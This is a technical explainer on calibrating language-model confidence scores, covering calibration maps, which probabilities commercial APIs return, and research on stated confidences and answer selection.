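| Map | Required input | Fitted numbers | Labels needed | Does it preserve order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | all class logits or probabilities (one is enough with two classes) | 1 | about 100 or more | keeps the predicted class; keeps the order of answers with two classes |
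| Platt scaling | one score per answer, preferably a logit | 2 | about 100 or more | yes, if the slope is positive |
| Vector scaling | all class logits or probabilities | 2K | dozens per class | no, and the predicted class can change |
| Matrix scaling | all class logits | K(K + 1) | many times K², or fewer with suitable penalties | no, and the predicted class can change |
| Dirichlet calibration | all class probabilities | K(K + 1) | as for matrix scaling | no, and the predicted class can change |
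| Histogram binning | one ordered score per answer, or only groups of answers | one per bin | about 100 per bin | no, since it creates ties and bins can swap places |
| Isotonic regression | one ordered score per answer | one per step | about 1,000 | never reverses it, but creates ties |
| Bayesian binning | one ordered score per answer | one per bin in each division, plus the weights | several hundred | not guaranteed |

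## What language model services return besides text

Anyone who runs a language model on their own computers can read every number that a calibration map might take as input, but a company that offers a model over the internet chooses what to return to users. In late 2026, several of the main models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return text but no probabilities.

### Three levels of access

Open-weight models give users the most access. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and compute the logit of every token in the vocabulary. Users can also read the hidden states and score text that the model did not write. For example, to compare four possible answers, a user feeds each one to the model after the question and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.

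Some services return token log-probabilities for the text they generate and, on request, for the most likely alternatives at each position. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its two main interfaces, gives a limit of 20 tokens per position and states that the service may return fewer. The range for Gemini, Google's family of models, is 1 to 20, according to LangChain, a software library for building on language models. These lists don't show how the text would have continued after an alternative token. If a model answers "Paris" and the list contains "It" as an alternative, the user can't tell whether an answer starting with "It" would have named Paris or Lyon.

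A text-only service returns the text and perhaps some administrative details, such as the number of tokens. The level of access determines which calibration maps a user can apply:

| Access | Calibration maps that work |
|---|---|
| Open weights | all of them, including temperatures computed from hidden states |
| Log-probabilities of the top tokens | Platt scaling, histogram binning, isotonic regression and Bayesian binning on the probability of the chosen answer; temperature, vector and Dirichlet scaling if the list covers every class |
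| Text only | none, until the user finds a substitute score; then the maps that take one score per answer |

Matrix scaling on the original logits requires open weights, but Dirichlet calibration is a close substitute.

### Building a distribution from a truncated list

Suppose a developer asks a question with four options, tells the model to reply with a single letter, and requests the five likeliest tokens. The service returns log-probabilities that correspond to these probabilities:

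| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "B" | 0.70 |
| "A" | 0.12 |
| "B" with a space before it | 0.10 |
| "The" | 0.04 |
| "C" | 0.02 |

The developer can turn the list into a distribution over the options in three steps:

1. Add up the tokens that stand for the same option. B gets 0.70 + 0.10, or 0.80.
2. Find the highest probability that each missing option could have. D is not on the list, so it can't be more likely than the last token listed, which has 0.02. It also can't exceed the probability that the five tokens leave over, which here is 0.02 as well.
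3. Divide each option's probability by the total for all the options. The confidence in B is 0.80/0.94, or 0.851, if D has probability 0, and 0.80/0.96, or 0.833, if D has probability 0.02.

The gap between 0.851 and 0.833 is small, but a calibration temperature above 1 widens it by raising small probabilities relative to large ones. At T = 2, which replaces each probability with its square root before the division, the confidence in B is 0.65 if D has probability 0 and 0.59 if D has probability 0.02. An option too unlikely to make the list can therefore still affect the corrected confidence. Longer lists mostly solve this problem. If the developer had requested 20 tokens and the last had probability 0.0001, the confidence at T = 2 would lie between 0.642 and 0.647.

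The developer still has to choose a value for D, and the upper limit is a cautious choice. The rule for choosing it should be the same on the calibration set as in later use, so that the fitted map can correct for part of the distortion.

The division in step 3 also leaves out the token "The", which would have started a sentence. It assumes that those sentences would have favoured the four options in the same proportions as the single-letter answers, which may be false. OpenAI's reference describes a setting that can prevent such replies by adding a number to the logits of chosen tokens. Adding the same large number to the logits of all four letters keeps their relative probabilities unchanged and practically rules out every other token.

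The service may not choose the most likely token. If it chose A in the example, the confidence in that answer would be 0.12/0.94, or about 0.13. Also, 20 tokens cannot cover a task with 100 classes, so the developer cannot use vector or Dirichlet scaling for such a task. The developer can still calibrate the probability of the chosen class by itself, ideally after giving each class a single-token label.

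### What the main providers offer

Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, and providers often hide this reasoning from users or show only a summary. OpenAI tells developers in *Using GPT-6* to remove the settings for log-probabilities and sampling temperature from any request with reasoning switched on. Users can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide, is therefore text-only in practice. The instruction implies that the three models that let users switch reasoning off can return log-probabilities when it is off, although OpenAI also warns that support for individual settings varies by model.

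Developers' experience with earlier models is a reason to test this first. GPT-5 rejected requests for log-probabilities. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported in early 2026 that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but that asking GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 for two or more tokens per position caused a server error. One developer later received 20 tokens per position from GPT-5.4, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The probability of the chosen token is enough for Platt scaling, but temperature scaling with more than two classes also needs the probabilities of the alternatives.

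Anthropic's Claude models return no log-probabilities. Anthropic has an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability settings as "ignored". A program that uses these settings therefore gets an ordinary reply without log-probabilities, usually with no error message. Each request to this interface also returns exactly one answer, whereas OpenAI's reference lists a maximum of 128.

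Anthropic's interface has the same gaps. Anthropic's *Create a Message* describes a reply that contains the text, the reason the model stopped and token counts, but no probabilities. The settings listed in Anthropic's *Method*, a page for users of its Ruby library, include none for requesting log-probabilities or several answers at once.

Newer Claude models also give developers less control over how the model answers. In an example from Anthropic's reference, the developer starts the reply with "The best answer is (", so the model only has to add a letter. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, these two models reject replies started this way. Both models determine when and how much to reason, and developers can't switch reasoning off. Requests must also leave out the sampling temperature. For the earlier Claude Fable 5 on Amazon's cloud service,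 the temperature must be 1.0 or unset, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*.

Google introduced log-probabilities, then withdrew them from its newer models within about a year. In July 2025, it announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses, and suggested classification as one use. The sample code in Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* prints the chosen token and its alternatives with their log-probabilities. Developers in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* wrote that the feature had worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until the service suddenly began rejecting their requests.

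A developer called J_Kvt asked on Google's forum whether this was a fault, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The answer, in August 2026, was that log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this was intended. A forum reply is weaker evidence than formal documentation, but this one agrees with the error messages. The reply does not cover Gemini 4, which Google released in October, so developers have to check that model with a test request.

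J_Kvt could still get log-probabilities from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Google is phasing out the Gemini 2.5 models. It limited them to existing users in September 2026. In December it announced that it would deprecate them and automatically route requests for them, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

Google has restricted sampling settings as well. It deprecated the sampling temperature for Gemini in July 2026, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* warn that Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores any value a developer sets. The situation for each group of models is:

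| Model | Token log-probabilities | Sampling temperature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | no | fixed by OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | apparently, with reasoning off | adjustable with reasoning off |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | no | fixed by Anthropic |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | no | fixed by Google |
| Open-weight model on the user's own hardware | all | adjustable |

Sampling temperature uses the same formula as temperature scaling, but the service applies it before choosing each token. It changes the text the model produces but doesn't give the user any information about the probabilities. It affects how much the model's answers vary when a user repeats a question, and that variation is one possible substitute for probabilities in calibration.

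Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company because they lack the hardware. The host may not return log-probabilities, even though the model's weights are public. OpenRouter's *Parameters* describes a service that forwards requests to many hosts and passes some settings on to particular ones, so the same model may return different information depending on which host handles the request. A developer who needs probabilities can choose a host that documents support for them or run the model directly.

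### Why the returned probabilities can mislead

The log-probabilities that some services return do not directly measure confidence in an answer. Post-training often makes the probabilities too high, and because an answer can be worded in several ways, the probability of one wording is lower than the probability of the answer. It is common to average the log-probabilities over tokens so that long answers do not seem unlikely merely because of their length. Google Cloud documents such an average for Gemini and suggests that a higher value indicates a more confident response.

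The average has a problem of its own, which is that filler words dilute the important ones. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney." and each word and the full stop is one token. The model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.55 and the other six tokens 0.99 each. The average log-probability is

$$\frac{6\log 0.99 + \log 0.55}{7} = -0.094$$

which corresponds to a probability of 0.91 per token. If the model had answered with the single word "Sydney" at the same probability, the score would have been 0.55. The longer answer gets a much higher score although it makes the same mistake with the same uncertainty.

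Reasoning causes a more serious problem. Write x for the question, r for the text of the reasoning and a for the final answer. Before the model has written anything, the probability that it will give answer a is an average over every possible course of reasoning:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

A service that returned the log-probability of the final answer would give only the last factor, $P(a \mid x, r)$, for the reasoning the model wrote on that attempt. Suppose the model's reasoning on a mathematics problem leads to 42 in 60% of attempts and to 48 in the other 40%. Once the reasoning reaches a number, the model repeats that number with probability 0.99 and gives the other one with probability 0.01. The overall probability of answering 42 is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. But the service would return 0.99 for 42 after one attempt and 0.99 for 48 after another.

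Both answers get the same score, so the score doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. A calibration map can't fix that. In practice, the final token may carry some information, for instance when the reasoning ends without a clear conclusion.

Including the reasoning tokens in the calculation does not solve the problem. If a model writes 500 tokens, each with probability 0.9, the probability of that exact text is $0.9^{500}$, or about $10^{-23}$. The number is tiny even when the reasoning is sound, because the model could have expressed the same steps in many other ways. When the reasoning is hidden, the user doesn't have these tokens at all. The only practical way to estimate the sum over possible reasoning texts r is to ask the question many times.

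OpenAI's rule therefore withholds log-probabilities where they would be least useful. The loss is greater for tasks that a model could answer at once, such as sorting emails into categories. With GPT-5.4, a developer could switch off reasoning and read the probability of the label, but GPT-6 Astra doesn't offer that option.

### Why providers withhold probabilities

Providers have said little about why they withhold log-probabilities. One reason appears on Google's forum and concerns the Interactions API, a newer interface to Gemini. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a developer called LossFunctionary asked why it had no setting for log-probabilities. The reply was that Google had simplified the interface by removing "candidates", the alternative answers to a request, so that developers get a single best answer. The older interface stored log-probabilities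 in each candidate's record, so removing the candidates may have removed them too. This doesn't explain why Google also turned off log-probabilities for the Gemini 3 models in the older interface. OpenAI stated only that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, in its error message for GPT-5, and Anthropic gives no reason in its pages on its interfaces.

The other reasons are inferences, and the most important is probably protection against copying. Research on model extraction has shown that outsiders can use detailed outputs such as log-probabilities to imitate a model or work out parts of its internal structure. Anthropic evidently worries about a related kind of copying, since its *Claude Platform release notes* mention a category of refused requests called "reasoning_extraction".

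One reason for fixing the sampling settings may be watermarking, which marks text so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. In the same notes, Anthropic warns that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might not carry its watermark if a developer changes the sampling temperature.

Cost and upkeep may also matter. In an older forum thread, *Get logprobs at output token level*, a Gemini user reported reaching a daily limit on log-probabilities after three requests. The server errors with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 suggest that OpenAI gave the feature little attention. If most customers now use reasoning models, for which the final token's probability means little, a provider has few commercial reasons to maintain the feature.

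## Why text alone gives calibration methods too little to work on

A text-only service returns no score for a developer to put into a calibration map. The developer can use a substitute, such as the model's own statement of how sure it is, but substitutes often take only a few distinct values. Any map that takes one number per answer can still be applied to such a coarse score, but the corrected confidences can separate right answers from wrong ones only as well as those few values allow.

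### A bare answer has no score

Suppose a developer grades 1,000 answers from a text-only model and finds that 800 are right. Without a score for each answer, a calibration map must give them all the same confidence. The best choice is the overall accuracy, 0.80. Like the constant forecaster in the first section, this confidence is calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, calculate that about 150 labels are enough to estimate the true accuracy to within 0.1 with at least 90% probability.

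Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove a general version of this. Let Y be 1 if the answer to input X is right and 0 if it is wrong. A predictor f is perfectly calibrated exactly when some function g satisfies

$$f(x) = P\bigl(Y = 1 \mid g(X) = g(x)\bigr)$$

The function g sorts the inputs into groups, and f gives every member of a group that group's accuracy. If there is only one group, f is the overall accuracy, and if every input has its own group, f is the true probability for that input. Calibration therefore involves finding informative groups and estimating the accuracy of each. A classifier's scores normally define the groups, and post-hoc methods use the calibration set to estimate the accuracies. A developer who sees only text can still label answers, but has to find the groups some other way.

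Simple features of the text don't help much. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested answer length as a score. In function calling, a language model writes a command for another program to run, such as a money transfer. Averaged over eight small open-weight models, length predicted whether the command was correct with an AUROC of 0.61 on a mix of four tasks. The AUROC fell to 0.49, no better than chance, when the mix also included requests that the available function could not satisfy. The sum of the token log-probabilities, which a text-only service doesn't return, had AUROCs of 0.76 on the first mix and 0.78 on the second.

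Once a developer has a confidence c from any source, more maps become available than some accounts suggest. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs*, consider temperature scaling better suited to "gray-box" models because it operates on logits. For models that return only text, they recommend methods such as histogram binning and isotonic regression. But any confidence strictly between 0 and 1 has a logit if the two classes are "right" and "wrong". Platt scaling can take that logit as its input, and temperature scaling becomes

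$$q = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(c)}{T}\right)$$

where q is the corrected confidence. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, applies both maps in this form to stated confidences, the numbers that models write when asked how sure they are. What is still missing is the probabilities of the other possible answers.

### An example with two stated values

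Suppose the model from the example states a confidence with each answer but uses only two values:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 510 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 290 | 0.725 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.175 = 0.13. Any function of the score gives one output for each input, so a score with k distinct values can produce at most k corrected confidences. This score has two values, and the ideal outputs for them are 0.85 and 0.725.

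Temperature scaling cannot make both corrections with a single temperature. Changing 0.95 to 0.85 requires a temperature of 2.94/1.73, or 1.70, while changing 0.90 to 0.725 requires 2.20/0.97, or 2.27. The temperature with the lowest negative log-likelihood is about 1.86, which gives confidences of 0.83 and 0.77. This compromise still removes most of the error, cutting the ECE to 0.028.

Platt scaling has two parameters, which is enough for two values. The slope a and offset b must satisfy

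$$2.944a + b = 1.735, \qquad 2.197a + b = 0.969$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.747a = 0.765 (allowing for rounding), so a is about 1.02 and b about −1.28, which brings the ECE to 0. The slope is close to 1 because the model is overconfident by nearly the same amount at both values on the logit scale, and an offset corrects that kind of error better than a temperature does. The developer loses nothing by being unable to use matrix scaling, since Mattei and Loureiro point out that it reduces to Platt scaling when there are two classes.

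A two-row lookup table that replaces 0.95 with 0.85 and 0.90 with 0.725 works just as well. This is histogram binning with one bin per value. With three or more stated values, Platt scaling usually couldn't match every accuracy on the calibration set, but a table still could.

Neither map helps a developer who wants 95% of published answers to be correct. The developer can publish the 600 answers with a stated confidence of 0.95, of which 85% are correct, or all 1,000, of which 80% are correct. Publishing a random subset of the 600 would leave the expected accuracy at 85%.

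A set with 95% accuracy may nevertheless exist. Suppose that 400 of the 600 answers are on easy questions, where the model is right 95% of the time, and the other 200 are on harder ones, where it is right 65% of the time. That makes 380 + 130, or 510 right answers, as in the table. A finer score might have separated the two kinds:

| Confidences | ECE | Discrimination term | Brier score | AUROC | Answers in a group with 95% accuracy |
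|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 | none |
| Two stated values, uncorrected | 0.13 | 0.004 | 0.175 | 0.59 | none |
| Two stated values, corrected | 0 | 0.004 | 0.156 | 0.59 | none |
| Three groups, corrected | 0 | 0.016 | 0.144 | 0.71 | 400 |

Before calibration, the stated values have a worse Brier score than a constant prediction of 0.80. Calibration makes them slightly better than the constant, but only the finer score lets the developer pick out the 400 reliable answers.

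### Why increasing maps cannot improve the selection

A developer who accepts only answers with a confidence of at least τ obtains a certain coverage, the share of answers accepted, and a certain risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Lowering τ raises coverage, usually at the price of more risk. Shen proves that a strictly increasing map g, which always gives a higher score a higher output, leaves every available combination of coverage and risk unchanged. For a finite set of answers, the proof is short:

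1. Take any threshold τ on the corrected confidences that accepts at least one answer. Let m be the smallest original confidence among the accepted answers. Every answer with an original confidence of at least m has a corrected confidence of at least g(m), and g(m) is at least τ. The threshold m on the original scale therefore accepts the same answers.
2. Take any threshold t on the original confidences. Because g is strictly increasing, c is at least t exactly when g(c) is at least g(t). The threshold g(t) on the corrected scale therefore accepts the same answers.
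3. Coverage and risk depend only on which answers the developer accepts, so both scales offer the same combinations.

AUROC doesn't change either. The result holds for temperature scaling of a single score at any temperature, and for Platt scaling with a positive slope. These maps are still useful for choosing a threshold. In the example, a developer who wants answers with at least an 80% chance of being right can set the threshold at 0.80 after calibration, whereas every answer would have passed that threshold before calibration.

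The same limit applies to choosing among several answers to one question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) is about systems in which a language model grades several candidate answers and the one with the highest grade wins. Applying a strictly increasing map to the grades does not change which candidate wins, except that ties may break differently. A map that also uses another property of the answer, such as its length, can change the winner, though not necessarily for the better.

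*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real scores with a perfect ranking, which would accept every right answer before any wrong one. In the example, a perfect ranking would give 100% accuracy at 60% coverage, because 80% of the answers are right. Ranking by the stated confidences gives 85%, so the gap is 15 percentage points both before and after Platt scaling. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-100 with three kinds of image network, temperature scaling lowered the ECE but left this gap largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks narrowed the gap the most, because it changed the ranking of the images.

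With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how predictions rank by confidence, and Rabanser and Papernot cite small measured gains from this reordering. These gains aren't available for a model that returns only text, because a single stated probability doesn't show how the model would divide the remaining probability among the other answers.

Maps that are not strictly increasing can change the ranking of answers. A lookup table reverses the order of two stated values if the lower one is more accurate on the calibration set, which improves selection if the difference is real and not an accident of that set. Histogram binning and isotonic regression create ties, which leave fewer thresholds to choose from. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using histogram binning to select answers because of these ties. Their objection does not apply if each stated value has its own bin,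 because answers with the same stated value were already tied.

Ties are a bigger problem for stated confidences than for ordinary classifiers. Rabanser and Papernot treat them as a minor source of error, bounded by the largest share of examples with the same score. This share is close to zero for a network with continuous outputs, but it is 60% in the two-value example, so the bound still allows a large error.

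### When no temperature is high enough

Temperature scaling of a stated confidence has another limit, which does not depend on the number of values. If every stated confidence is above one half and the model's accuracy, acc, is below one half, no temperature can calibrate the model. Shen's proof has three steps:

1. A confidence above one half has a positive logit. Dividing it by a positive T leaves it positive, so every corrected confidence is still above one half.
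2. ECE is a weighted sum of absolute gaps, and it can't be smaller than the absolute value of the sum of the signed gaps. That sum is the difference between the average corrected confidence $\bar{q}$ and the accuracy.
3. Since $\bar{q}$ is above one half and acc is below it,

$$\text{ECE} \;\ge\; \bar{q} - \text{acc} \;>\; \tfrac{1}{2} - \text{acc}$$

If a model is right 30% of the time and always states a confidence of at least 0.80, its ECE stays above 0.20 at every temperature. Platt scaling can lower it further, because a slope of 0 and an offset of −0.85 would give every answer a confidence of 0.30. This problem with temperature scaling does occur in practice. In eight of the 22 combinations of small model and task that Shen tested, the best temperature was at the upper limit of the search.

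Temperature scaling would still fail if the model stated lower confidence for a few answers. Suppose the model states a confidence above one half for 95% of its answers and is right on 30% of those. If no bin extends across one half, the same argument applies to these answers alone, and the ECE after scaling must exceed 0.95 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.19.

Temperature scaling can lower the top-class confidence much further when a service returns the probabilities of all K classes. A high temperature then brings that confidence close to 1/K, or 0.25 with four options. Suppose the four probabilities are 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. A temperature of 13.4 lowers the top one to 0.30. If the developer knows only the 0.90, the same temperature lowers it to 0.54, because the probability it loses can go to only one alternative, "wrong", instead of three separate wrong options.

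A developer who knows that every question has K options can bring back the lower floor by assuming that the remaining probability is divided equally among the other K − 1 options. Substituting these probabilities into the softmax formula gives

$$q = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(c) + \log(K-1)}{T} - \log(K-1)\right)$$

With K = 2, this is the ordinary formula. With four options and a stated confidence of 0.90, a temperature of 13.1 gives 0.30. The formula is Platt scaling with a slope of 1/T and an offset that depends on T and K. The developer has to fit only T, which may be an advantage when there are few labels. Open questions have no fixed list of options, so the developer has to fit the offset as well.

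### Stated confidences of exactly 0 and 1

Language models can write "100%", which has an infinite logit. Dividing that logit by a temperature, or multiplying it by a positive slope and adding an offset, leaves it infinite, so neither method can correct a model that is often wrong when it writes "100%". A stated confidence of 0% likewise stays at 0%.

Developers therefore cap the confidence just below 1. The cap they choose can greatly affect the result. At a temperature of 2, a stated confidence of 1 becomes 0.91 with a cap of 0.99 and 0.99 with a cap of 0.9999.

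Fitting the map after choosing the cap reduces the dependence on the cap. Suppose a model is right on 85% of the answers it gives with a stated confidence of 1 and on 72.5% of those it gives with 0.90. Platt scaling matches both accuracies with either cap, but the slope is 0.32 with a cap of 0.99 and 0.11 with a cap of 0.9999. A stated confidence of 0.95 is then corrected to 0.77 under the first cap and 0.74 under the second. In one of Shen's examples, Platt scaling corrects a stated confidence of 1 to 0.94, which is possible only if the software first replaces the 1 with a smaller number.

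A lookup table avoids the problem because it treats "100%" as a label for a group and never computes a logit. But it has no entry for a value that did not appear in the calibration set.

### Why few values make fitting easier

A coarse score limits discrimination, but it also makes the accuracy at each value easier to estimate. Suppose a developer has 200 labelled answers in the same proportions as before, 120 with a stated confidence of 0.95 and 80 with 0.90. The observed accuracy has a standard error of about 0.03 for the first group and 0.05 for the second. If the same 200 labels were spread evenly over 20 values, each value would have only ten labels, and the standard error of its observed accuracy would be about 0.13.

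Gupta and colleagues show that one kind of guarantee requires grouping. The guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it holds however accuracy varies with the score, assuming only that the calibration examples and later ones are drawn independently from the same distribution. They prove that no strictly increasing map can give a useful guarantee of this kind when scores vary continuously. With such a map, a guarantee that holds with 90% probability must allow an error of at least 0.2, however many labels the developer collects.

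A continuous score almost never takes the same value twice. A developer may have one labelled answer with a score of 0.9137 and none with a score of 0.9138, so the labels alone cannot establish the accuracy at either score. Platt scaling fills the gaps by assuming that accuracy follows a smooth curve of a particular shape. The theorem means that the developer cannot drop this assumption by collecting more data. However, the assumption is often reasonable, and the theorem does not imply that Platt scaling works badly in practice.

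Groups solve the problem because each one contains many answers with the same score. For histogram binning with B equal-count bins, Gupta and Ramdas prove that with probability at least 1 − α, every corrected confidence is within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2B/\alpha)}{2N}}$$

of the bin's true accuracy, where N is one less than the smallest number of labels in a bin. To balance precision against the number of distinct confidences, they suggest 5 bins for 1,000 labels, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000. The corresponding errors at α = 0.1 are at most 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06. The bound is cautious. On a dataset of credit card defaults, 500 labels were enough to bring the error of ten bins below 0.1 for about 90% of cases, while the theory asks for 1,500.

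A developer calibrating an ordinary classifier has to group its scores and loses some of their detail, whereas stated confidences are already grouped. If the developer uses all 1,000 answers in the two-value example as a calibration set, a bound of the same form applies directly, with N as the number of labels in each group. With at least 90% probability, the table's entry for 0.95 is within 0.055 of the true accuracy and its entry for 0.90 is within 0.068.

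This reliability does not make the score more informative. A constant confidence of 0.80 would be the easiest to guarantee, but it would not distinguish one answer from another. To find the 400 reliable answers in the example, the developer needs a second piece of information. They could ask each question again, using one more request each time, and record whether the model gives the same answer. If the model repeats its answers mainly on easy questions, this check would split the answers stated at 0.95 into a more accurate group and a less accurate one. Two scores with k and l values can form up to k × l groups, but each new group needs its own labels. In the example, four groups would share the 200 labels, an average of 50 each.

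## Confidence the model states itself

A developer who receives only text can ask the model to state its confidence next to its answer, as a number or a phrase. This uses a few extra tokens and works with any service. The number refers to the answer itself, so unlike a token probability, it does not shrink when the answer can be worded in many ways. But the model generates the number the same way as any other text, and it is not guaranteed to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right.

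### Ways of asking

Developers can ask in four main forms:

| Request | Example of a reply | Score for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One number | Canberra, 95% | 0.95 |
| Several guesses with probabilities | Canberra 80%, Sydney 15%, Melbourne 5% | 0.80 |
| A probability for every class | positive 85%, neutral 10%, negative 5% | 0.85 |
| A phrase | Canberra, almost certain | whatever number the developer assigns to "almost certain" |

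The developer can request the confidence together with the answer or in a second message. In a variant called self-probing, the developer shows the model its answer in a separate conversation and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. For problems with several steps, the model can state a confidence for each step, and the developer multiplies them, so five steps at 0.95 each give an overall confidence of 0.77.

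Asking a model for several guesses tends to lower its stated confidence in the first one. Psychologists have found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. There is also an arithmetical reason: the probabilities of competing answers should not add up to more than 1, so a model that gives its second guess 0.30 should give its first at most 0.70.

### From training to asking

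In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans expected a model would have to learn to state its confidence. They trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 problems, mostly addition and subtraction, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a target confidence. The target was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem, so an easy multiplication problem could get a low target because most problems of its type were hard.

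They then tested the trained model on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 100, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, compared with 0.341 for the constant confidence that scored best on the training problems. On multiplication and division it scored 0.155, no better than the constant's 0.153. Training had taught the model something about which answers were doubtful, but its confidence also reflected how hard the training problems were. GPT-3's median accuracy on those was only 21%, so the model was underconfident on the questions with several correct answers, where the median was 65%.

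Putting 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as training. However, in that test Lin and colleagues averaged the five most likely tokens, weighted by probability, instead of using the stated number. This requires log-probabilities.

Later models needed neither training nor examples. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested five models that had gone through post-training. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The expected calibration errors (ECEs) for GPT-4 were:

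| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten repeated answers that agree | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One stated number | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Phrase, with values from a survey of people | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| Phrase, with values from measured accuracy | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

Asking for four guesses greatly reduced the calibration error on the two harder sets, but it did not help in choosing which answers to trust. On SciQ, the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage was 0.843 with one number and 0.815 with four guesses. Temperature scaling removed most of the difference in calibration on SciQ, leaving ECEs of 0.084 and 0.059 respectively. A developer with labelled examples can therefore get much of the benefit of a better prompt by fitting a calibration map.

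Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found weaker results in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, which covered a wider range of tasks, including arithmetic, law and ethics. They asked five models to state their confidence as one number. GPT-4 did best, with an average ECE of 0.180 and an average AUROC of 0.627, while GPT-3 had 0.520 and 0.513. Most stated values were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%, which the researchers suspect comes from imitating how people write about confidence.

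A confidence score can have a low ECE and still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In one of their cases, GPT-4 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It got 93.6% of the answers right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. The ECE was only 0.064, the gap between 100% and 93.6%, but right and wrong answers all had the same score.

No way of asking for confidence was best on every task and model. Self-probing had the most consistent advantage with GPT-4, and listing several guesses did best with GPT-3.5. A larger benchmark, *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, found that reliability depends strongly on the prompt, although some prompts gave well-calibrated scores. A developer should therefore settle on a prompt before collecting a calibration set, because a calibration map fitted with one prompt may not work with another.

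### Eight values for 872 sentences

More recent models still use few distinct values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked the open-weight model Qwen3-32B to classify 872 film-review sentences from SST-2, a standard sentiment test, as positive or negative. The model stated only eight different confidences, from 60% to 98%, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers.

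Suppose a developer wants the accepted answers to be at least 98% accurate. One threshold rejects 23.6% of the answers and leaves the rest 97.9% accurate. The next threshold rejects 39.7% and leaves the rest 98.7% accurate. No threshold gives a result in between, so the developer has to reject another 16% of all answers to make up the missing 0.1 percentage points.

The same clustering appeared on three other tasks: grading sentiment on five levels, sorting questions into ten topics, and judging how relevant products were to a search. Averaged over the four tasks, each model's five most common values on a task made up 92% of its stated confidences for Qwen3-32B and 96% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Switching on reasoning hardly changed the clustering, and using a scale from 0 to 9 made it worse.

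### How interpolation can inflate a score

Merdjanovska and colleagues compared scores using the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share of answers rejected at each possible threshold. The area under the curve summarizes how well a score supports rejection, and a larger area is better. By convention, accuracy is 1 when every answer is rejected.

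A score with few distinct values gives only a few points on this curve, and the area under it depends on how a program connects them. Linear interpolation draws straight lines between the points. Stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy of one threshold until the next. The two methods give nearly the same area for a score with thousands of values, but the areas can differ widely for a coarse score.

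Take a score that gives 90% of answers the same top value. Of these, 70% are right, and of the other 10%, half are right. Overall accuracy is 68%. The curve has three points:

| Share rejected | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1 (by convention) |

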